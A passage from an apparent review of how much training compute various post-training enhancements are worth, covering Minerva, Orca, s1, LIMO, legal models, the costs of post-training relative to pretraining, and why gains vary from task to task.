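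PaLM 8B took about 4e22 FLOP to train. A gain of 1,700 corresponds to a plain model trained with about 7e25 FLOP, nearly twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A gain of 1,200,000 corresponds to more than a thousand times that model's compute. The PaLM models cover only a 67-fold range, so both estimates extrapolate the line far beyond its data.

Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that scores don't grow in a straight line. The PaLM scores support this, because they rose faster between the larger models. They gained 2.9 points from 8B to 62B and 4.4 points over the slightly larger step from 62B to 540B. A sigmoid also speeds up like this when scores are near zero. If a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% passes through the 8B and 540B scores, the gain from fine-tuning falls from 1,700 to about 230, and the gain with voting falls from 1,200,000 to about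 1,200.

The fit gives less dramatic results on the other tests:

| Test | CEG from the new training text alone | CEG with voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |

Repeating the calculation for the 8B model gives nearly the same numbers, except on GSM8K, where it gives about 2.4 instead of 5. The 62B model gives about 6 on GSM8K, so the published value may come from a different model size. On MATH, using the 62B model instead of the 8B model would raise the estimate from 1,700 to about 500,000.

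Minerva's advantage over general models didn't last. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model that Alibaba released in 2024, scored 84.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, while Minerva 540B scored 50.3% on the full test with majority voting. Developers of general models now put far more mathematics into pretraining, so the model without specialised training in a new comparison would already have much of what Minerva's corpus added.

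### Programming puzzles that a model writes itself

Developers can generate training data for coding instead of collecting it, because they can check a program by running it. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Patrick Haluptzok and colleagues in which a language model wrote programming puzzles and proposed solutions. A Python interpreter ran each solution, and the model trained on the correct ones. The improved model could then write more puzzles.

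The experiment used GPT-Neo, an open model family with sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a million puzzles, about 100 million tokens, improved the smallest model more than switching to the largest would have. The CEG is therefore above about 22 (2.7 billion / 125 million). This comparison is cleaner than most in the review because the models share a design and a pretraining corpus.

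The result depends on how many attempts the model gets. The bound of 22 comes from a test in which a problem counts as solved if any of 100 programs is correct, and the CEG is larger with ten attempts. The baseline had no special training for code, and Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain over a stronger baseline.

In a separate experiment, a small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% after training on a larger model's unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when the interpreter had removed the wrong ones. Checking more than doubled the gain, from 14 points to about 31. For question answering, where no interpreter can judge the result, other researchers have filtered by agreement among a model's own answers. This filter is weaker because a model can repeat the same mistake.

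### Learning from a larger model's answers

Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. Its developers asked two stronger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a large and varied set of questions, prompted them for detailed explanations, and trained a LLaMA model to imitate the answers. The dataset had six million examples, which is small only compared with a pretraining corpus, and the developers trained on each example four times.

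Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on two collections of tests, AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard, so Davidson and colleagues took the ratio of the two models' training compute as the CEG. They assumed that ChatGPT's training compute, which OpenAI has not published, was between 3e23 FLOP (GPT-3's) and 2e24 FLOP (a tenth of GPT-4's estimated total). Orca took about 8.2e22 FLOP, so the ratio is between about 4 and 24. The published figure of 10 is the geometric mean of those bounds, √(4 × 24).

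For the LATS scaffold, the review instead estimates that GPT-3.5 took 2e24 FLOP to train, the top of the range used for Orca. With that value, Orca's CEG would be 24.

The comparison is also flawed because LLaMA and ChatGPT come from different developers and were trained on different data. ChatGPT had gone through post-training, and a model without it would have needed more compute to match ChatGPT, so the estimate is too low. But Orca's training data depended on GPT-4, and the estimate leaves out GPT-4's own compute. A developer at the frontier can't use the method in the same way, because there is no larger model to learn from.

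A common objection is that a student model may copy its teacher's style more than its ability. It can write confident, well-organised answers that people like, even when the answers are wrong. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, for the related concern that imitation may improve performance only on tasks the training data cover, which would leave the student less general than its teacher.

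Orca's results weaken the first version of the objection because AGIEval uses questions from standardised tests such as the SAT and LSAT, where a fluent wrong answer gets no credit. The results are less informative about the second version. Davidson and colleagues consider Orca remarkably general, but its training questions were so varied that the tests may not have gone far beyond them.

### A thousand examples

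The claim that about a thousand examples are enough dates from LIMA, a 2023 project. According to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), LIMA found that 1,000 examples could be enough to tune a model to respond as users prefer. Users' preferences depend partly on format and tone, which a model can learn quickly, so LIMA left open whether a thousand examples could also improve reasoning.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on mathematics and science. They collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

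The researchers also trained the same model on other selections from the pool. AIME 2024 is a competition with 30 problems, and the table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
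| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The chosen 1,000 examples did about as well as the full 59,000. This supports the claim, but the AIME scores are weak evidence because one problem is worth 3.3 points. The true difference between the two sets could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the large one. The selection method also mattered little on MATH, where 1,000 random examples produced most of the gain.

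On Epoch AI's slope for GPQA Diamond, the 8.6-point gain from the chosen examples is worth roughly a fivefold increase in training compute. A change at answering time raised the scores a little further, bringing the AIME score to 56.7%. When the model was about to stop reasoning, software added the word "Wait", and the model often went on to check its work.

Only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set were correct, according to the automatic grader. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning. The gain can't have come mainly from learning correct answers. With Haluptzok's puzzles, by contrast, removing wrong solutions more than doubled the benefit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, which used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it performed better.

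In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on only 817 problems. They started from tens of millions of candidates, discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve, and kept problems that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They then chose solutions that explained the hard steps at length and checked intermediate results. The average in the table covers ten tests, mostly of mathematics.

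| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA | Primary-school mathematics | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 49.9 |
| 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 32.3 |
| 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 39.0 | 58.3 |
| 817 from LIMO | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Fine-tuning on NuminaMath lowered every score, so its CEG is below 1. Fine-tuning on OpenThoughts, whose solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, tripled the AIME score but made the model worse at primary-school mathematics and science. Ye and colleagues attribute the NuminaMath result to uneven solutions and the OpenThoughts losses to unfocused problems. The LIMO model improved on all ten tests, including several in Chinese, though its training examples were not in Chinese. None of the ten tests covers writing, conversation or general knowledge,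 so they would not detect losses in those areas.

The difficulty of the training problems seems to explain much of the benefit. When the researchers trained the model on R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems, it scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than with 500 easy problems. It also scored 91.2% on MATH. Solution quality mattered about as much. With the same 500 problems, training on the best solutions raised AIME scores about 15 points above training on the worst.

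The size of the gain is uncertain because the two research groups measured the same untuned Qwen model differently. It scored 26.7% on AIME in one study and 16.5% in the other. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem and always used the most likely next token, while Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 partly random answers. The studies also differ on GPQA, where QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, scored 54.5% in one and 65.1% in the other. On Epoch AI's slope, LIMO's 18.7-point gain on GPQA would be worth about 36 times as much training compute, seven times the estimate from the other study, but the mismatch in scores makes that comparison doubtful.

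### Was the ability already there?

Both groups think their examples mostly activated an ability the model had acquired in pretraining. If so, 817 examples can't be worth a fixed amount of compute, because the gain depends on what the model had already learned.

Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The two models have the same design and number of parameters, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially for mathematics and code. After training, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. Even without the 817 examples, Qwen2.5 did better than the tuned Qwen1.5 on both tests.

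That is good evidence that a small dataset needs a well-prepared model. A more specific objection is that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on synthetic data, such as worked solutions from other models, so the new examples only brought out a format it had already learned. The Qwen comparison can't settle this, because the two versions may differ both in synthetic solutions and in the amount and quality of ordinary mathematical text they were trained on. A proper test would compare two models with the same pretraining compute, only one of which had been trained on synthetic solutions.

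The examples did more than tidy up the model's answers, though. Muennighoff and colleagues generated up to 64 answers per problem from the untuned Qwen model and submitted the most common one, but the untuned model still scored below the tuned one. On the problems it got wrong, the correct answer may have been among those generated, but it wasn't the most common.

As described earlier, MATH's training problems helped PaLM but not Minerva, which also suggests that ordinary worked solutions add little once a model has seen plenty of mathematics. The 2025 datasets instead contained long solutions in which the model tries an approach, questions it and checks the result. Models trained on the better LIMO solutions wrote longer answers with more self-correction. Part of the gain therefore comes from longer thinking, as Ord found in reasoning models, and requires extra compute for every question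 the user asks.

The models tuned on small datasets compared well with general models only for a short time and on a narrow range of subjects. Both beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, on AIME and MATH but fell behind it on GPQA. The full version of o1 scored 74.4% on AIME, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached about 88% on AIME problems in the chart that Ord used. Distilled models trained on more data also did better, and one of the same size, trained on 800,000 of R1's examples, scored 72.6%.

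### Small legal models against large general ones

Specialised models have their clearest advantage in classification, where the answer is one of a few labels. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) compared models on identifying the kind of reasoning in legal texts. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a category or includes wrong ones. GPT-4, given only instructions, scored 0.46 on the simpler task and 0.22 on the harder one. LEGAL-BERT, a small model for legal text that had trained on labelled examples, scored 0.82 and 0.70.

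LEGAL-BERT has 110 million parameters, according to *LAMUS* (2026), a study of arguments in US court decisions. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but its predecessor GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as LEGAL-BERT. That ratio isn't a CEG, because a BERT model can't follow a written instruction, so there is no curve of plain models to compare LEGAL-BERT with, and GPT-4 belongs to another family. The result does show that a few labelled examples of the right kind can be worth more than general ability on a task with fixed categories.

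The evidence is mixed for legal models that write answers. Two studies from 2024 used LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks:

- *InternLM-Law* (2024) describes a specialised model built on a general one with 7 billion parameters. It beat its base model on every task and GPT-4 on every category of task. Some other legal models did worse than general ones, often because they followed instructions poorly.
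- *LawGPT* (2024) reports a legal model that averaged 17.4 on eight of the tasks, barely above the 16.7 of a general 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and far below GPT-4's 54.0. On one task, predicting a prison term from the facts and the relevant law, it scored 40.8 against LLaMA's 54.2.

Specialisation can also make a model worse at related tasks. *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) reports that SaulLM-7B was trained on 30 billion tokens of legal text, then on general and legal instructions. In tests reported in *SaulLM-7B* (2024), it clearly beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, at spotting legal issues, recalling rules, interpreting texts and understanding rhetoric. It did worse at applying a rule to reach a conclusion, which depends more on deduction than on legal knowledge. Its developers suggest adding mathematics to the training data. The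 two models also received different instruction tuning, so the legal text may not have caused the weaker result.

The most recent comparison suggests that a specialised model can still lead by a small margin. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an average of 0.68 over twelve labour-law tasks for a purpose-built model, 0.61 for the strongest general models and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. The researchers designed the benchmark alongside their model, which may favour the model. Its advantage was largest on legal knowledge and classification, but it trailed leading general systems at extracting claims and points of dispute from case documents. Many of the smaller baselines lost marks by refusing to answer between 25% and 75% of the extraction questions.

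## What do these enhancements cost compared with pretraining?

Most of the techniques in the 2023 review took less than 1% of pretraining compute to add, though some multiplied the compute needed for every answer by 80 or more. Some later training used more. DeepSeek's reasoning training in 2025 took about 5% of the compute used to train its base model, and in 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported using more than five times its base model's compute on further training.

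### The 2023 review's cost estimates

For each technique, Davidson and colleagues estimated the one-time compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the model's pretraining compute. They also estimated the compute needed for each answer, as a multiple of what the model needs without the technique.

| Technique | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | 1 to more than 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
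| WebGPT (web browser) | more than 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Retro (retrieval) | more than 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2 to more than 26 | 0 | 5× to 50× |
| Step-by-step prompting | more than 9 on several tests | 0 | up to 10× |
| Tree of Thoughts (scaffold) | no estimate | 0 | 100× |
| LATS (scaffold) | more than 10 | 0 | 80× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
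| Step-level verifier | 8, compared with an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1× |
| AlphaCode's six techniques | 6 | 0.45% | under 2× |
| Minerva (scientific text) | 5, or more than 67 on the hardest tests | 10% | 1× |
| Minerva with majority voting | more than 6, or more than 2,000 on the hardest tests | 10% | more than 16× or 64× |
| Orca (learning from a larger model) | 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| Self-written programming puzzles | more than 22 | 0.04% | 1× |
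| InstructGPT | 1 to more than 3,900 | 0.31% | 1× |

Toolformer shows how the review calculated a one-time cost. Its fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, and each step processed 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 262 million tokens. The underlying model, GPT-J, has about 6 billion parameters, so the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives

2,000 × 128 × 1,024 × 6e9 × 6 ≈ 1e19 FLOP

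GPT-J took 1.5e22 FLOP to pretrain. Fine-tuning it took about 0.06% as much, which the review rounds up to 0.1%. This estimate leaves out the compute GPT-J used to insert tool calls into a large collection of web pages and check which ones helped.

Most of the other entries are simply ratios of token counts, because the model is the same size in pretraining and post-training. The verifier, for example, trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. That is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion that GPT-3 processed in pretraining.

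For Minerva, the review compared computing time instead. The extra training used 1,024 chips for 29 days, or about 710,000 chip-hours, while pretraining took about 7.4 million. Those totals match the 540B model. But the CEG of more than 67 comes from the 8B model, whose extra training used about 21% as many tokens as its pretraining, twice the figure in the table.

Seven of the ten techniques that need fine-tuning are estimated to use less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. InstructGPT probably shouldn't be one of them, since OpenAI's compute figures for its two main training stages add up to about 1.8% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. A technique at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and one at 0.01% would cost $5,000.

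The inference compute figures need more careful reading because their baselines differ. A step-level verifier uses 1× the inference compute only relative to an ordinary verifier, which already has to score every candidate answer. AlphaCode's figure of under 2× is relative to a system that already generates a thousand or more programs per problem. WebGPT's 1× looks too low, because the model reads a new prompt before each browsing command and may issue many commands before it answers. Toolformer's 1× leaves out the compute used by its tools, one of which is a language model.

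### When the saving on training runs out

An enhancement that multiplies the compute needed to run a model by 200 can cancel the saving from a smaller training run. The verifier is a good test because its CEG comes from a direct comparison, in which a 6.7B model choosing among 100 answers slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175B model on grade-school word problems. Generating and scoring 100 solutions takes 200 times as much compute as generating one with the small model, if scoring a solution takes as much compute as writing it.

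Compute per token is proportional to model size, so the small model with its verifier uses

200 × 6.7 / 175 ≈ 7.7

times as much compute per answer as the large model on its own.

The review doesn't calculate when this extra compute exceeds the saving, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, each solution has 200 tokens, and both models were pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

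| | 175B model, one answer | 6.7B model with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.15e23 FLOP | 0.12e23 FLOP |
| Each answer | 0.70e14 FLOP | 5.36e14 FLOP |

The smaller run saves 3.03e23 FLOP, but each answer then takes an extra 4.66e14 FLOP. The extra compute cancels the saving after about 650 million answers. Training the verifier takes about 6e18 FLOP, too little to matter.

A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that point in less than two years, and one that answers ten million would reach it in about two months. A researcher could run the whole GSM8K test of roughly 1,300 problems half a million times before reaching it. Davidson and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, saying that one-time costs matter more to someone who wants to demonstrate an ability and running costs matter more to someone who serves many users.

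The break-even point probably comes sooner when measured in money. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but less in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. If answering questions used chips half as efficiently as pretraining, the saving would be used up after about 325 million answers.

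Using the GPT-3 models also makes the verifier look more efficient than it would with compute-optimal models. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so a model with 26 times the training compute has 26 times the parameters. Under the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model with 26 times the compute has only about five times the parameters. The verifier would then use about 39 times as much compute per answer as the larger model, and this extra compute would cancel the saving in training compute after about 260 million answers.

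Techniques that add little compute per answer avoid this problem. If a fine-tuned 8B model can match a much larger one with a single answer, the developer saves compute in training and on every answer. Step-by-step prompting falls in between. At ten times the compute per answer, Google's 62B PaLM model uses about 1.15 times as much compute to run as the 540B model it beat on word problems.

Even at 200×, a single user needs little compute. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of an H800, a common data-centre chip, at 9.89e14 operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, one H800 could do the verifier's 5.36e14 operations in about five seconds.

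### What the compute figures leave out

Step-level judging needs the least one-time compute of the techniques that require fine-tuning, 0.001% of pretraining, but that figure excludes the large amount of human labour needed to label the steps. The review counted 80 million training tokens, from two passes over 800,000 labelled steps of about 50 tokens each, and compared that with its rough guess of 10 trillion tokens for GPT-4's pretraining. If people took 30 seconds to read and label each step, the work would take about 6,700 hours, more than three years for one full-time person.

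The entry also takes its compute figure and its gain from different experiments. The 0.001% is for the GPT-4-sized verifier, while the CEG of 8 is for the much smaller system trained on that verifier's labels.

Orca depends on larger models in the same way. Its fine-tuning took about 1.9e21 FLOP, or 2.5% of its pretraining compute, but it learned from answers generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those answers total about 6 billion tokens if the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, as the review assumes. Generating that many tokens with a model the size of GPT-3 would take about 2e21 FLOP, roughly as much as the fine-tuning. The review estimates that GPT-4's own training took 2e25 FLOP, more than 200 times as much as Orca's.

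Whether to count a teacher model's training toward the cost of a small model that learns from it is partly a matter of definition. The teacher also serves other users, and a company that uses a competitor's model as a teacher doesn't pay to train it. Denain and Wu cite a recent case in which Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Across all developers, though, the small model is cheap only because someone else's spending on the expensive teacher is left out, and it couldn't exist without that teacher.

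Failed experiments are probably a larger omission. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

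The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from assumed chip speeds and rental prices. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Because the figures combine pretraining and post-training, they don't show how many failed attempts preceded any one enhancement. They suggest that the cost of a final run is a poor estimate of the cost of discovering a method. Copying a published method should cost much less than discovering one.

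Davidson and colleagues also left staff time out of their estimates. Reinforcement learning has added to the staff time needed, because someone has to write the problems, the tests that check the answers and the simulated environments where a model practises.

### Post-training after 2024

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until reasoning models appeared. The ratio then began to change, and from about September 2024 developers could gain at least as much by tripling post-training compute as by tripling pretraining compute.

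Epoch AI illustrates the effect with hypothetical costs of $200 million to pretrain a model and $2 million to post-train it. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives the same performance on a base model that cost $20 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training's share rises from 1% to 9%. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

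GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI thinks this is because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, since doing the same to one the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more time and more experiments. It also thinks GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

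Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal pretraining after eight months. Epoch AI expected this growth not to last much more than a year, because each further increase would soon require multiplying the whole training budget.

DeepSeek has published figures for both stages of one model family. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,788,000 GPU-hours for the base model and its first round of post-training, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Post-training took only 5,000 of them, about 0.2%. The company then built its reasoning model on the same base, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the extra compute:

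| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a preliminary model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

That total is about 5% of the base model's compute, and nearly 30 times what DeepSeek had used to post-train V3. Counting only the last training stage would give about 1.5%. Neither percentage includes DeepSeek's trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which convinced the company to go ahead at full size. The V3 total also excludes earlier research and test runs.

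The extra 5% raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 59.1% for V3 to 71.5% for R1, a gain equivalent to about 11 times the training compute on Epoch AI's slope for that test. The score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 39.2% to 79.8%. R1 costs more to run, however, because a reasoning model writes much longer answers. It also did slightly worse than V3 on a test of following formatting instructions.

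In 2026 some developers went far beyond 5%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 had already shown the two using about the same amount in 2025. Cursor built its next model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For the version released in May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute came from the company's own training.

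These are a company's claims about its own product, without FLOP counts. The compute they cover also isn't all for reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a first phase of continued pretraining on a data mixture that emphasises code, much like Minerva's extra training on scientific text. If Cursor counted compute the same way both times, its own training went from three times the base model's compute to about 5.7 times. Over the same step, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 61.7% to 69.3%. Better methods may account for some of that gain.

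Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times as much total compute as its base model. A larger pretraining run with the same total compute would have done as well, unless Cursor's training improved the model more than 6.7 times the pretraining compute would have. Cursor still had a reason to post-train, because Moonshot had already trained the base model. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

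*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on Xiaomi's open models, reports that reinforcement learning on the larger model cost $2.6 million. Generating attempts took 43.8% of that, updating the model 43.5%, and the grader that scored the attempts 12.7%. The grader therefore cost about $330,000, more than DeepSeek's published total for R1. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers publish this kind of breakdown along with the total.

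The largest developers disclose much less. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of that amount, so post-training's share is unknown.

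Small projects can still be cheap. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to research questions with search tools, using about 240 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $3,600. The cost depends heavily on how wide a range of tasks the developer wants the model to handle. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 examples, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is the same size, but its developers trained it for chat, programming, tool use and long documents as well as mathematics. They used about 26.6 million fine-tuning examples, nearly 80 times as many, followed by a longer series of reinforcement learning stages.

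## Why does the same enhancement help greatly on one task and not at all on another?

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a post-training technique can vary widely from task to task. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates that Davidson and colleagues published for six techniques. It leaves out their figure of 0.05 for step-by-step prompting on an algebra test, which they call meaningless.

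| Enhancement | Lowest CEG | Highest CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | 1, questions in foreign languages | more than 20, facts, arithmetic and dates |
| Retro (retrieval) | about 1, article summaries | more than 43, Wikipedia articles |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2, everyday physics | more than 26, language understanding |
| Step-by-step prompting | 1.2, exam questions | more than 67, letter puzzle |
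| InstructGPT, on benchmarks | 1, many language tests | more than 130, common misconceptions and summaries |
| Minerva (scientific text) | 5, word problems and science exams | 1,700, competition mathematics |

A technique can have a large compute-equivalent gain (CEG) because it fixes what was making the model fail, or because extra training compute barely raises scores on that test. The CEG also depends on the size of the model.

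### What was making the model fail

A model may get a question wrong because it makes an arithmetic error, lacks a fact or misreads the question. A calculator fixes arithmetic errors, a search engine supplies missing facts, and solved examples or instruction tuning correct misreadings. Each does little for the other kinds of failure.

Sprague and colleagues traced most failures on mathematics and logic problems to carrying out the steps, and they tested this by separating planning from execution. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. It then stated the answer at once, worked through the plan step by step, or handed the plan to software that computed the answer. Working through the plan gave much better results than answering at once, so having a plan didn't account for most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. The software did better still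 in most cases, which means step-by-step reasoning only partly fixed the weakness in execution.

Written reasoning doesn't always help with questions that need several steps. MuSiQue and StrategyQA both require combining several facts, but step-by-step prompting gave no overall improvement on MuSiQue, while it helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA. Sprague and colleagues found no feature of non-mathematical questions that indicated when step-by-step prompting would help.

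Models that can switch a reasoning mode on or off show a similar pattern. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) includes questions from 72 domains where, according to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), thinking brings little or no benefit. Simple factual questions are typical, because a model can't recall a fact it never learned by thinking longer.

Enhancements have little room to help on tasks that a model already does well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. On four tasks where scores were near the maximum, Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without thinking. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes when it thought first, perhaps because the long reasoning introduced errors into a task it could already do.

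The limiting weakness also depends on the model. *ActuBench* (2026) tested six models with and without reasoning on the same multiple-choice actuarial questions. Reasoning raised scores by about 3.5 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2 points.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, found the same dependence at the level of single problems. Which problems post-training fixed depended mostly on the base model. The study covered 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter base models and up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Improvements on rarely solved problems had a correlation of about 0.9 between separate groups of runs on the same base model, but only 0.25 between the two base models.

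Duan also tried to predict the improvements before training, using how often the base model solved a problem, how likely it was to write a correct solution, and how often a larger model succeeded. Together, these three measures explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other.

### Whether anything can check the answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and so does choosing among many answers. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason reasoning models improved far more on mathematics than on creative writing, where a program can't easily tell a good story from a dull one. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics.

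Checkability doesn't explain every case. On AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 writes well and probably took more compute to train. Epoch AI found that the CEG of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Software can mark the answers to both tests, so checkability can't account for that difference.

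Post-training can help on one task and hurt on another even when software can score both. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models and measured the share of tasks that a model failed however many times it tried. For Gemma-4-12B, that share fell from 53% to 26% on a test of calling software functions in conversation, but rose from 22% to 45% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three other models changed in the same directions. If a user can make many attempts, post-training therefore has a CEG above 1 on the first test. Under the same condition, its CEG on WebShop is below 1, provided that larger base models do better there.

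### The slope of the plain curve

The rest of the variation comes from the way points turn into compute. With b for the points that plain models gain per tenfold increase in training compute, and Δ for the points that an enhancement adds, the straight-line formula from the first section is

CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

The table applies this to a gain of 8 points. The last column shows how the result changes if the estimate of b is wrong by one point in either direction.

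| Points per tenfold compute (b) | CEG of an 8-point gain | CEG if b is off by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 to 14 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 460 to 100 million |

The same enhancement is worth 2.5 times the training compute on one test and 10,000 times on another, though the larger value is far less certain.

Minerva, Google's PaLM model with extra training on scientific text, shows how much of the spread the slope can produce. This table gives how far the 8-billion-parameter version scores above a straight line fitted to the three plain PaLM models.

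| Test | Points gained | Points per tenfold compute | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.8 | 4.0 | about 1,600 |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate problems) | 5.6 | 3.0 | about 70 |
| MMLU-STEM (science exams) | 13.9 | 20 | about 5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 10.9 | 29 | about 2.4 |

Minerva gained about as many points on MATH as on MMLU-STEM, but its CEG is over 300 times higher on MATH because PaLM's MATH score improved so slowly with model size. Of the four tests, MMLU-STEM had the largest gain in points and OCWCourses the smallest, yet OCWCourses had the second-highest CEG. Someone who saw only the CEGs might conclude that the scientific text had barely helped with MMLU-STEM's exam questions.

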